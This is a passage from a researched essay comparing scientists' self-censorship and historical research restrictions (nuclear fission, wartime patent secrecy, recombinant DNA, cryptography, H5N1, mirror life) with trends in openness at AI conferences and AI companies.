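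This gap matters when interpreting the AI surveys. Researchers who say that methods must always be shared may still leave some unpublished, just as the scientists in Kempner's study praised open inquiry while avoiding certain questions. A survey of principles can therefore miss quiet restraint and exaggerate dramatic restraint, such as resigning.

Some of the scientists held back because they needed access. Companies would not let industrial psychologists ask employees about sexual harassment or some kinds of discrimination. One student had to redesign her thesis around a less controversial subject. Kempner also told CBS News that some researchers had not published findings that would undermine a group they depended on for data. Outside evaluators of AI models also depend on access that a developer can withdraw, though that doesn't show that any of them has softened a report.

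Kempner and colleagues interviewed only one computer scientist, so their figures provide almost no evidence about computing. The interviews also date from 2002 and 2003. Their method of questioning researchers carries over to AI, as does their warning that written rules may account for only a small part of what researchers avoid.

### After a political attack

Kempner's next study began with a political dispute over grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In July 2003 a member of Congress proposed cancelling five grants, four of them for studies of sexual behavior. The proposal failed by two votes. That October, a congressional staff member sent the NIH a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers, most of them for studies related to sexual behavior, drug use or HIV. A conservative lobbying group later said it had written the list. The NIH reviewed and defended every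 grant on the list and withdrew no money.

For *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) interviewed 30 of the researchers involved and then surveyed all 162, two to three years after the dispute. Eighty-two completed the survey.

| What they reported | Share of the 82 |
|---|---|
| Removed words such as "gay", "AIDS" or "needle-exchange" from later grant applications | 51% |
| Reframed studies to make them less politically sensitive | 7% |
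| Dropped studies or chose not to renew them | 17% |
| Changed jobs, left the country or left academic research because of the dispute | 4 people |

The first kind of self-censorship mostly disguised the research without changing it. "I do not study sex workers," one respondent wrote, "I study 'women at risk'". The researchers who dropped studies gave up much more, avoiding topics such as condom use, childhood sexual abuse and adolescent sexual health.

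The attack also made some people more determined. About 10% felt only pride at being on the list, and another 37% felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. But even researchers who said they were more committed to their work disguised parts of it, because they believed this was how they could keep doing it.

In ABC News' *'Chilling Effect'*, an NIH official named Kington said that the agency had not changed the way it reviewed applications, and a director at the Guttmacher Institute, which studies reproductive health, said that his organisation had not felt constrained. Both statements could be true without contradicting Kempner's findings, because a researcher who expects a hostile review may never submit the proposal, even if reviewers would have treated it fairly.

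Researchers who had stayed silent may also have ignored the survey. Three people refused to take part because they feared their answers might be subpoenaed, while eight were enthusiastic about participating. Even if none of the nonrespondents had changed anything, about 26% of the whole group would have removed words and about 9% would have dropped studies. Those figures are minimums for what researchers would report. Kempner warns that researchers may misremember their reasons and that the study cannot prove the dispute caused the changes.

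Nobody could easily check the answers against public records, because the researchers had removed the words people would search for. The same problem arises in AI when a company leaves a method out of a paper without saying so.

### Taboos in psychology

In *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024) studied what scientists are reluctant to say to one another. They first interviewed 41 scholars to find out which conclusions were taboo. In late 2021 they invited 4,603 psychology professors to take a survey about ten of these conclusions, and 470 responded. The ten included claims about evolved differences between men and women, genetic explanations of racial differences in test scores, and discrimination within universities.

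Professors disagreed so widely that, for every claim, at least one was completely certain it was true and at least one was completely certain it was false. They also rated, from 0 to 100, how reluctant they would be to share their beliefs in a professional setting, such as a conference. Average reluctance ranged from 26 to 50 across the claims. For nine of the ten claims, those who believed the claim were more reluctant to speak.

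Staying silent can distort what a field appears to think. Suppose 40 of 100 professors believe a claim but only half of them say so, while the 60 who don't believe it speak freely. An observer would hear 20 people for the claim and 60 against, and would conclude that 25% believe it instead of 40%. The claim may still be false, but colleagues would misjudge how much disagreement there is.

Professors with tenure, which protects them from being dismissed for their opinions, censored themselves about as much as those without it, scoring 40.0 on an overall index of self-censorship compared with 40.6. The professors most feared attacks on social media, being shunned by colleagues and being called names, and tenure doesn't protect against any of these. They rated the risk of being fired much lower. This suggests that legal protection for employees at AI companies who speak out would relieve only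 some of the pressure on them.

Most of the professors opposed suppressing research for its conclusions. They rated reasons for retracting a paper on a scale where 100 meant always legitimate. Data fraud scored 99, possible harm to vulnerable groups 30, and the risk that extremists would misuse the results 22. According to The Psychologist, the vast majority thought that only compelling evidence of harm could justify suppression.

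AI researchers seem more willing than the psychologists to take precautions, since most of those in Zhang's survey wanted a review even for work with only "some chance of adverse impact". But the two groups were judging different kinds of restraint. A psychologist who suppresses a conclusion leaves readers with nothing, whereas an AI researcher can publish the finding and withhold the trained model. The AI researchers who thought methods should always be described were defending much the same principle as the psychologists.

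### What each design can show

These studies differ most in how close their questions come to actual conduct:

| Who answered | What the researchers asked about | What the answers can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2019 | Principles and hypothetical acts | Which kinds of restraint colleagues would accept | Saying that one would resign is free |
| AI researchers, 2025 interviews | What companies would probably do | How people close to the decisions explain secrecy | Few people, and no count of their own choices |
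| Computer science students | Concerns and actual job applications | Whether stated concerns affect a real choice | Little experience and few alternatives |
| Scientists in several fields, 2002–2003 | Their own and colleagues' past decisions | How people learn what to avoid | Too few people to estimate a rate |
| NIH researchers after the dispute | What they changed | A rough minimum for one group after one event | Memory, and no comparison group |
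| Psychology professors | Beliefs and reluctance to speak | Which views people are likely to hide | Reluctance is not the same as silence |

Asking researchers what they have done gives better evidence of restraint than asking what they would do, but the answers have their own biases. A researcher who dropped a weak project may later remember it as a sacrifice, and another may forget a topic they abandoned after one conversation. Neither kind of question can detect ideas researchers never had because their training led them to other topics.

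Published papers offer a partial check on what researchers say about their own restraint. In the papers on AI hacking agents described earlier, researchers acknowledged possible misuse far more often than they reported a countermeasure. A survey could compare researchers' statements with their papers directly by asking those who left out their code why they did so.

None of the AI studies described here measures how often researchers actually hold back work. To measure this, a survey would have to ask a representative sample of AI researchers which projects they had considered in the past year, which of those they had dropped, delayed or published only in part, and why. The people running the survey would need to protect the answers well, because an employee who explains why a company kept a method secret may be breaking a confidentiality agreement.

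### Fear of controversy and fear of causing harm

The scientists Kempner studied mostly feared consequences for themselves, such as lost funding, bad publicity or an attack on their laboratory. The drug-discovery researchers who used MegaSyn to design poisons feared what other people might do with their work. Both groups held something back, but the NIH researchers removed words to avoid attention, while the MegaSyn team published a warning that they knew would attract it.

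The two fears can even lead to opposite decisions. Researchers who stopped studying condom use or needle exchanges gave up work that might have saved lives. In AI, a doctoral student told Field and colleagues that an academic who raised the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds ever better AI, risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Another interviewee, at a frontier developer, said that academics worried about losing funding if they discussed it. If the danger is real, academics who stay quiet to protect their reputations leave everyone else less prepared.

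But concern for others and self-protection are not always easy to separate. A neuroscientist told Kempner's team that people who study sexual orientation worry about helping groups that treat homosexuality as a disease. Such a researcher may fear both the harm to other people and the anger of colleagues who would blame them for it. One sociologist said he would not study genetics and IQ even for "a billion dollars", so he was not simply protecting his funding, though the reason he gave was that ideology made the subject impossible to study.

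Some academics' fear of harm can make others afraid of controversy. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* cites surveys in which 9% to 25% of academics, and 43% of doctoral students, supported campaigns to dismiss scholars who had reported controversial findings. People who join such a campaign may sincerely want to protect a vulnerable group, but a scholar who watches it may drop a similar project only to keep their job.

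Researchers sometimes learn from controversy as well. A neuroscientist in Kempner's study said that arguments with animal-rights activists had made scientists around the world more careful about how they treated animals. He had come to agree with part of the criticism he faced. The employees who protested against Project Maven may have had a similar effect on colleagues who had never thought about military uses, though nobody measured this.

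An interviewer could distinguish fear of controversy from concern about misuse by asking whether the researcher would have published the work if nobody could ever find out who had done it. Anonymity would remove most of the fear but would not reduce the harm, so a researcher concerned about misuse should still say no.

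## What happened when other sciences restricted research?

The scientists Kempner interviewed had mostly learned what to avoid from stories about colleagues. In other cases, scientists or officials have openly proposed a limit and said what it should cover, so historians can check who kept to it and what followed. Five well-known attempts had very different results. The earliest, among physicists in 1939, failed within weeks but succeeded a year later with many of the same people.

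### Nuclear fission

In December 1938, scientists in Germany found that neutrons could split the uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split further nuclei, and the chain reaction might power a reactor or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard proposed in 1935 that nuclear physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with one another. He also patented his early ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work and suspected he wanted the patent for the money.

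In January 1939, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission research secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" He doubted that a chain reaction would happen and thought the cautious course was to play the idea down, while Szilard thought it was to assume that a chain reaction would happen and prepare for it.

On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard remembered telling Joliot that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. In Weart's vaguer summary of the letter, Szilard wrote that perhaps physicists should prevent publication, and that he would cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later, Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission experiments without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot's team published its finding that fission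 releases neutrons.

Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then argued for secrecy. Fermi still disagreed, but he went along with the majority and had the journal delay the papers.

At the end of March, Szilard's group cabled Paris with a full plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and a group in Washington promised to cooperate. Niels Bohr went along with it, although he doubted that anyone could hide important results from military experts.

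Joliot refused, cabling that his opinion was "to publish now". He believed in open science, and he thought that a bomb was many years away but nuclear power much closer. His team would need money to develop nuclear power and might not get it if others published first. The team also doubted that everyone would keep to such a pact, since as far as they knew only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were promoting it. In addition, a news service had wrongly reported that the Washington group had already announced the French result.

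On 22 April, the French published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but their paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany who had read it alerted their governments, and both countries began official research. Secrecy might have delayed these programmes, but physicists would still have thought of a bomb. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a history of reactions to the discovery, describes the growing prospect of a bomb as common knowledge in 1939.

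Szilard tried again in 1940. He withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back his thesis. He also suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications they needed for their careers. That spring, Fermi and Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but kept it secret after George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, made the same request. The official American history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, nevertheless lists Fermi among those behind the early efforts to restrict publication.

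In June, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium, without seeing its connection to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who chaired a new subcommittee on uranium at the National Research Council, asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee cleared harmless papers for publication and circulated sensitive ones among a few researchers. Breit told the editors that he expected the sensitive papers to be published eventually with their original dates, so the delay would not deprive physicists of credit. Within a few weeks, the committee controlled American publication on fission, without government participation.

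Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons and tried to use deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, which they never had enough of. But the secrecy also alerted Soviet physicists, who noticed that the names of prominent American scientists had disappeared from the journals and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb.

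In 1940, American physicists began withholding papers on nuclear fission to keep the results from Germany. This lasted much longer than a similar attempt in 1939, but it did not slow the American project, because the physicists kept working. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that fission papers had disappeared from the journals and correctly inferred that the research was continuing in secret. The United States used two atomic bombs in 1945.

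### What secrecy orders did to inventors

In July 1940, while Breit's committee was getting started, Congress allowed the US Patent Office to order inventors to keep their inventions secret. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses these orders to measure how secrecy affects later invention. The office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, affecting roughly one patent application in 25, in fields including radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. Recipients could not disclose the invention or receive a patent, and had no right of appeal. After the war, officials cancelled nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945.

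Gross found 8,475 of the secret applications in government archives, and 6,353 of them had become patents by 1979. He left out patents from the atomic bomb project, most of which stayed secret. He compared patent holders, mostly firms, before and after the war, according to the share of their wartime applications that officials had made secret. The table shows how much less likely they were to patent again in an area of technology if officials had made all their applications in that area secret rather than none.

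| Patent holders | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27 percentage points | 30 points | 25 points |
| Those with fewer than 20 patents before the war | 67 points | 65 points | 40 points |
| Those without wartime research contracts from the government | 40 points | 38 points | 26 points |
| Those with such contracts | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

If officials had made half of a firm's applications secret, the estimated effect would be half as large. Contractors could still work for the government, but a small firm without a contract might have had nobody to sell to. Some firms may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks this is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the effect was strongest among small firms, and large firms would find it easier to rely on trade secrets.

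To find out how secrecy affected other inventors, Gross counted later patents that cited the secret ones. Officials had picked out important inventions, which attract more citations anyway, so he relied on differences in how long inventions were kept secret rather than simply comparing secret patents with ordinary ones. Most orders ended on the same day, so an invention from 1940 had usually been secret for much longer than one from 1945. He compared each secret patent with patents of the same year and type, accounting for whether officials had reviewed them for secrecy.

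Gross estimates that longer secrecy made patents by firms without government research contracts about 13 percentage points less likely ever to be cited. Secret patents from 1940 were 6.5 points less likely to be cited than similar patents that officials had reviewed but left public, while those from 1945, which were secret for less time, were 6.4 points more likely. The effect is modest, since later inventors cited 86% of all such patents at least once. Gross found no such effect for contractors' inventions, perhaps because contractors could get permission to share secret work with military suppliers.

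The loss seems to have been temporary. Patents with long and short periods of secrecy differed mainly in how often inventors cited them three or four years later, and the gap then faded. Gross calls this a "lost generation" of follow-on invention. He found a similar delay in the chemical company Du Pont's catalogues. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, compared with about 10% of terms from other patents, but the difference had disappeared by 1949.

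Secrecy also seems to have worked. Gross tracked technical words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents. Other patents and published books rarely used these words until 1945, when their use jumped. This shows that the public did not see the inventions, but Gross could not observe what German or Japanese engineers knew.

The estimates have other weaknesses. Citation records begin only in 1947. If officials had become more selective during the war, the later secret patents would also have been better than the earlier ones, but Gross found no sign that they had. He also could not tell whether the country as a whole invented less, because the technologies with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war.

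A secrecy order denied an inventor a patent and often a market, so Gross's results for firms are a poor guide to what an AI company loses by choosing secrecy. His citation results are more relevant because they concern outsiders who could not build on work they had not seen.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1971, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to take DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents and put it into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later, new techniques had made it much easier to join DNA from different species, and more scientists became worried.

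In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment. The first would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Some of the signatories had invented the techniques and gave up experiments of their own. No one is known to have violated the pause.

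In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to replace a pause on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms with precautions that became stricter the riskier an experiment seemed, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms. For many experiments, scientists also had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants still ruled out a few experiments, including copying DNA from the most dangerous microbes.

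In June 1976, the NIH turned these ideas into rules for the laboratories it funded. Scientists who broke them could lose their grants. Despite these rules, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, briefly stopped some of the work at Harvard and MIT because residents had not taken part in the decision. The NIH relaxed the rules from the late 1970s, as researchers gained experience without causing the feared accidents. By the early 1980s, most experiments needed few special precautions.

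The restraint on recombinant DNA research lasted as long as the scientists who proposed it thought it was needed, and it did not stop the field. Genentech, founded in 1976, announced in 1978 that it had used bacteria to make human insulin. The absence of accidents does not show that containment prevented any, because the experiments may have been safe from the start. The scientists at Asilomar concentrated on accidents and mostly set aside deliberate misuse.

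Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest that AI researchers could study a precedent from biology, where specialist organisations assign microorganisms to risk classes. Berg was doubtful about repeating Asilomar. He wrote in 2008 that most of the scientists in the 1970s had worked at public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many now worked for companies.

### Public cryptography

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, long dominated research on codes in the United States. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for two people to communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key. Researchers at MIT soon turned the idea into a practical system. The NSA feared that foreign governments would learn to protect messages the agency had been able to read.

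The US government's first attempts to control cryptography research went badly. In 1977, an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that publishing papers on cryptography might break arms export rules. In 1978, under a peacetime successor to the wartime programme that Gross studied, the government imposed secrecy orders on two inventors of encryption devices, including George Davida of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. Both protested publicly, and the government withdrew the orders.

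The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought a voluntary arrangement. In 1981, a study group of academics and officials recommended that researchers send their manuscripts to the agency before publishing. The NSA could ask authors to change or withhold a paper, but they could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

Some researchers sent their papers to the NSA for review, and the agency seldom objected. Others sent copies to colleagues at the same time, so the review could do little to keep their work secret. The arrangement faded during the 1980s as researchers organised their own conferences and businesses began to need encryption. In 1989, the NSA persuaded Xerox not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle, but someone with a copy posted it online.

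The NSA failed partly because it could not explain the harm without revealing which codes it could break. Researchers had to take its word, while the benefits to privacy and business were obvious. The NSA also had little control over funding. In 1980 it offered to fund part of a research proposal by Leonard Adleman, one of the MIT inventors, but he refused because he did not want the agency to control his work.

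Mathematicians at Britain's equivalent agency had discovered much the same methods by 1974, but the British government kept their work secret until 1997. Academics rediscovered the methods within a few years of the original discovery, so the secrecy mainly kept the British mathematicians from getting credit.

### H5N1 influenza

In 2011, Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately created versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in influenza research. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, although it rarely spread from person to person. The NIH had funded both projects. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

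In December 2011, a US government advisory board asked both journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The following month, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind.

The redaction never happened. Health officials who monitored bird flu wanted to know which mutations to look for, and there was no system for deciding who could see the withheld details, like the one that now exists for Microsoft's study of protein design. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication after a delay. In March, after seeing revised papers and new information, the advisory board voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government.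 Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

The pause in experiments lasted about a year, longer than the researchers had planned. They ended it in January 2013, after several governments had reviewed their safety rules, but researchers who relied on American money had to wait for new US rules. From October 2014 to December 2017, the US government stopped funding some experiments that might make influenza and certain other viruses more dangerous.

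In this case, limits on experiments lasted much longer than the attempt to limit publication. By the time the advisory board saw the papers, the viruses existed and reviewers had read the methods. A funder can act earlier, by stopping an experiment before it produces results that might need to be withheld.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. All known organisms use only one form of the building blocks of DNA and only one form of the building blocks of proteins. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms, so immune systems, viruses and predators that recognise molecules by their shape might not be able to stop it.

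Thirty-eight scientists warned in December 2024 that mirror bacteria could cause fatal infections in many plants and animals, including people (Adamala, Agashe et al., *Confronting risks of mirror life*). They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, because they thought others could fairly easily remove the safeguards once someone had made a safe version. They also expected mirror antibiotics and resistant crops to protect only a fraction of the living world.

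Some of the authors had hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been working on a mirror cell but changed course in 2023 after studying the risks, according to Common Dreams. Ornes reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that somebody at the foundation Open Philanthropy suggested looking into the risks, and that in 2019 the foundation began funding biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt at MIT that included mirror life.

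Adamala and colleagues wanted funders to refuse any project that aimed to create mirror bacteria. They also recommended preventing anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a complete set of mirror proteins. They proposed no new restrictions on most single mirror molecules, which may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

Other scientists responded quickly. Two of the authors wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at making mirror bacteria had stopped. After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined them in signing a statement against creating mirror life. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for a global forum to define red lines. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended voluntary commitments by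 scientists and funders as a step towards government action.

Formal rules have been slower. In February 2026, The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reported that the UK's main research funder had only added mirror biology to its guidance on research with a risk of misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, was disappointed that no immediate moratorium had followed the warning. In July, BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* reported that no group was known to be working on mirror organisms. In November, Glickstein's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) estimated that scientists might be able to make a mirror organism in 10 to 30 years.

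Scientists disagree about how early research toward a mirror cell should stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins in a cell, could make useful drugs but would also bring a mirror cell closer. Fady would prefer that nobody made one, but could accept it if researchers never put it into a cell. Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote the warning, wants research to stop well before a working mirror bacterium, because if the limit were set close to that point, even a small violation could be disastrous.

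Some scientists doubt the danger. David Perrin of the University of British Columbia told BBC Science Focus that some mirror molecules provoke strong immune responses in animals and that several common antibiotics should still work. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin argued in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would compete poorly with natural ones. Researchers can test some of these claims using mirror molecules, without making a mirror organism.

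So far, this restraint has required little sacrifice from almost anyone except the few scientists who gave up a long-term goal. Nobody can yet make a mirror bacterium, and Adamala and colleagues see few benefits that other methods could not provide. Restraint will be harder to maintain if the technology becomes easier and someone finds a profitable use. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, John Glass, one of Adamala's co-authors, says he could imagine a drug company promising to keep mirror life safely contained. George Church of Harvard, another co-author, says in the same article that a mischievous person could "start with what we've already published".

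That remark also points to a risk in the warning, which came with a 300-page report on how someone might make mirror bacteria and what the bacteria might do. Its authors accepted the risk of drawing attention to the idea in order to get a wide discussion early. Szilard had faced the same problem of timing in 1935, when he predicted that many people would consider action "premature" until it was too late.

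### What lasting restraint had in common

Five conditions seem to have helped. The table separates the two attempts to restrict fission research because they turned out so differently.

| Attempt | Few capable groups? | Specific harm? | Agreed boundary? | Someone able to enforce it? | Little money at stake? | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Yes | Yes, but many doubted it | No | No | Not for the French | A few weeks |
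| Fission, 1940 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Journal editors | Yes | Until 1945 |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Yes, though hypothetical | Yes | The NIH | Yes, at first | Seven months' pause, then years of graded rules |
| Cryptography | No | Known mainly to the NSA | No | No | Less and less | Never fully |
| H5N1 experiments | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Funders | Yes | About a year, with later pauses in funding |
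| Mirror life | Yes | Yes, though disputed | For the organism, not its parts | Funders, in part | So far | Two years so far |

These cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, and several conditions usually occurred together. The two fission attempts offer the best comparison. The physics and many of the people were the same in 1940 as in 1939, but war had made the harm easier to believe, and Breit had found a way to bring every American journal into the agreement while protecting authors' credit. He also no longer needed Joliot's consent, because France was at war and its scientists had stopped publishing on fission.

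AI only partly meets the first condition, that few groups can do the work. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, but many more people can use a published method or copy a model's weights. Two students reproduced GPT-2, whereas Joliot's team in France needed a powerful radioactive source and unusual skill. Restrictions can also fail when few groups are involved, since Joliot's team alone was enough to defeat the 1939 plan.

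AI developers can describe some harms precisely, such as an attack on a company's network, and test whether a model could cause them. They have much more trouble identifying what harm would follow from a general improvement in reasoning or training. Cryptographers faced a milder version of this problem, because the same encryption could protect a bank or a foreign army.

It is also harder to agree on which AI research to restrict. In 1974, a biologist could read Berg's letter and tell whether it covered a planned experiment. An AI developer often discovers what a model can do only after training it. A limit on computing power would be easier to apply in advance, but better methods allow developers to train equally capable models with less of it. OpenAI promised to withhold scaling "as needed" without specifying when that would be.

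The funders and journals that enforced limits in biology have little power over frontier AI companies, which raise their own money and publish on their own websites. Conferences and public funders could still restrain academics. Governments can enforce limits on companies, as the United States did when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, but it acted alone and soon lifted the controls.

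The most obvious difference is money. Biologists agreed on limits at Asilomar the year before Genentech was founded, and no company sells mirror bacteria. Anthropic raised tens of billions of dollars when it went public. Joliot's worries about funding for nuclear power helped persuade him to publish, even though much less money was at stake.

Researchers also risk learning from the wrong field. Shevlane and Dafoe found that AI researchers had borrowed heavily from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from that field. One of the students who copied the model criticised the delay because software companies often get only about a month to fix a flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe advised comparing AI with several fields before adopting the rules of any one.

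Biology is also a misleading model because the pauses of 1974 and 2012 stopped experiments, so the scientists who wanted the limits gave up the results too. An AI company that withholds a method but keeps using it is acting like the American physicists who kept their work secret after 1940 but continued it. That kind of secrecy can last for years because the people who keep it give up little.

AI research best meets the conditions in narrow areas such as biological models, where scientists can identify the harm and public funders pay for much of the data.

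## Is AI research becoming less open?

Researchers who publish at the main AI conferences share far more code and data than they did ten years ago, but most large AI companies disclose less about their models than they did in 2024. Both trends are possible because companies now build nearly all the leading models but account for a shrinking share of conference papers.

### More code at conferences

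*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) examined 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. Among the 92% that were not purely theoretical, the share with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%, and the share with neither fell from 29% to 4%. Most of the change was in code, which authors shared in 13% of papers in 2014 and 69% in 2024. Open datasets were already common, and their use rose from 68% to 91%.

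The team had too many papers to read by hand, so it gave the text of each one to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to answer a list of questions and quote the passage that supported each answer. The team first refined the questions on 400 papers that people had already classified, then checked the model's answers on 160 random papers. The error rates imply that people found open code in 74 of those 160 papers and the model found it in 81. The true share of papers with open code is therefore probably a few percentage points lower than the published share, but an error of this size can't explain a fivefold rise.

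A paper counted as having open code if it mentioned a link, even if the link was dead or led to only part of the program. This matters because shared code often doesn't run. In an older study, Collberg and Proebsting could run the code from only 48% of 601 computer science papers that had shared it.

Coakley and colleagues also estimated what share of papers another team could reproduce. They used a small study in which researchers tried to repeat published experiments, succeeding with six of seven papers that shared code and data (86%) and five of 15 that shared only data (33%). In 2024, 64% of papers shared both and another 27% shared only data, so the estimate is 0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33%, or about 64%. (The match with the share of papers that shared both is a coincidence.) The same calculation for 2014 gives 28%.

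Seven papers are too few to support a precise figure. If the true success rate with code and data were 50% instead of 86%, which is plausible with so small a sample, the estimate for 2024 would fall to about 41%. The increase in sharing is much better established than the increase in reproducibility. The data also end before the *Financial Times* reported DeepMind's six-month embargo on some papers, so they do not measure its effects.

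### Lower scores for companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on what they disclose about their main AI model, giving one point for each of 100 items disclosed adequately. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power; 30 concern the model and its release; and 36 concern what happens once people use it. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then dispute their scores.

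The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. However, the researchers had changed the test. Only nine of the 100 items stayed the same, while 36 were revised and 55 were new. Some items became harder to satisfy. For example, a company could previously earn a point by vaguely describing what its model could do, but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

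The companies in the index also changed, with five leaving after 2024 and four joining. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team's own summary, gives the newcomers' scores as 32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba, and 14 each for xAI and Midjourney. The nine companies scored in both years averaged about 49 in 2025, only five or six points less than the year before. Roughly two thirds of the 17-point fall therefore comes from the change in companies.

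Even among those nine, large gains at IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, hid losses elsewhere. The researchers have scored six companies in every edition, and all six fell in the last year:

| Company | Score in 2023 | Score in 2025 | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 66 | Down by less than 10 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 46 | Down 5 |
| Google | 40 | 41 | Down 6 |
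| Amazon | 12 | 39 | Down 2 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 35 | Down 14 |
| Meta | 54 | 31 | Down 29 |

The average score of these six fell by about 10 points between 2024 and 2025. It was still higher in 2025 (43) than in 2023 (36), even though the test had become stricter. Only Meta and OpenAI, the two highest scorers of the six in 2023, now score lower than they did then.

The 2024 scores were unusually high partly because companies had started filling in reports for the index, and many revealed things they had never published. That year 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with only 30% in 2025. Anthropic and the French company Mistral were among those that stopped, so the researchers had to find the information and compile their reports themselves. Reports compiled this way scored about half as high as those written by companies, although companies that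 decline to write a report may also be more secretive.

The clearest evidence of lost openness comes from companies that stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before, because a change in the index's questions can't explain these cases. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but didn't name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data. Meta had described its rules for what Llama 2 should refuse to do, but gave no similar account for Llama 4, which it released without a technical report. Mistral's main model in the index had open weights in 2024 and closed weights in 2025, and its score fell from 55 to 18.

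Open weights don't guarantee a high score either. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta all released the weights of their main models, and all three scored below the average.

### What companies say about their silence

Some companies explained why they withheld items. Anthropic said it withheld 27 of the 100 as proprietary information "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google declined to disclose 30 and sometimes gave reasons. It said that details of its training data could help someone poison the data by inserting harmful material. It also said that exact figures for computing power could show competitors how it builds models and help "bad actors" to reverse-engineer them. This last explanation combines a commercial reason with a safety reason, as OpenAI's did for withholding details of GPT-4, and the commercial reason is stronger.

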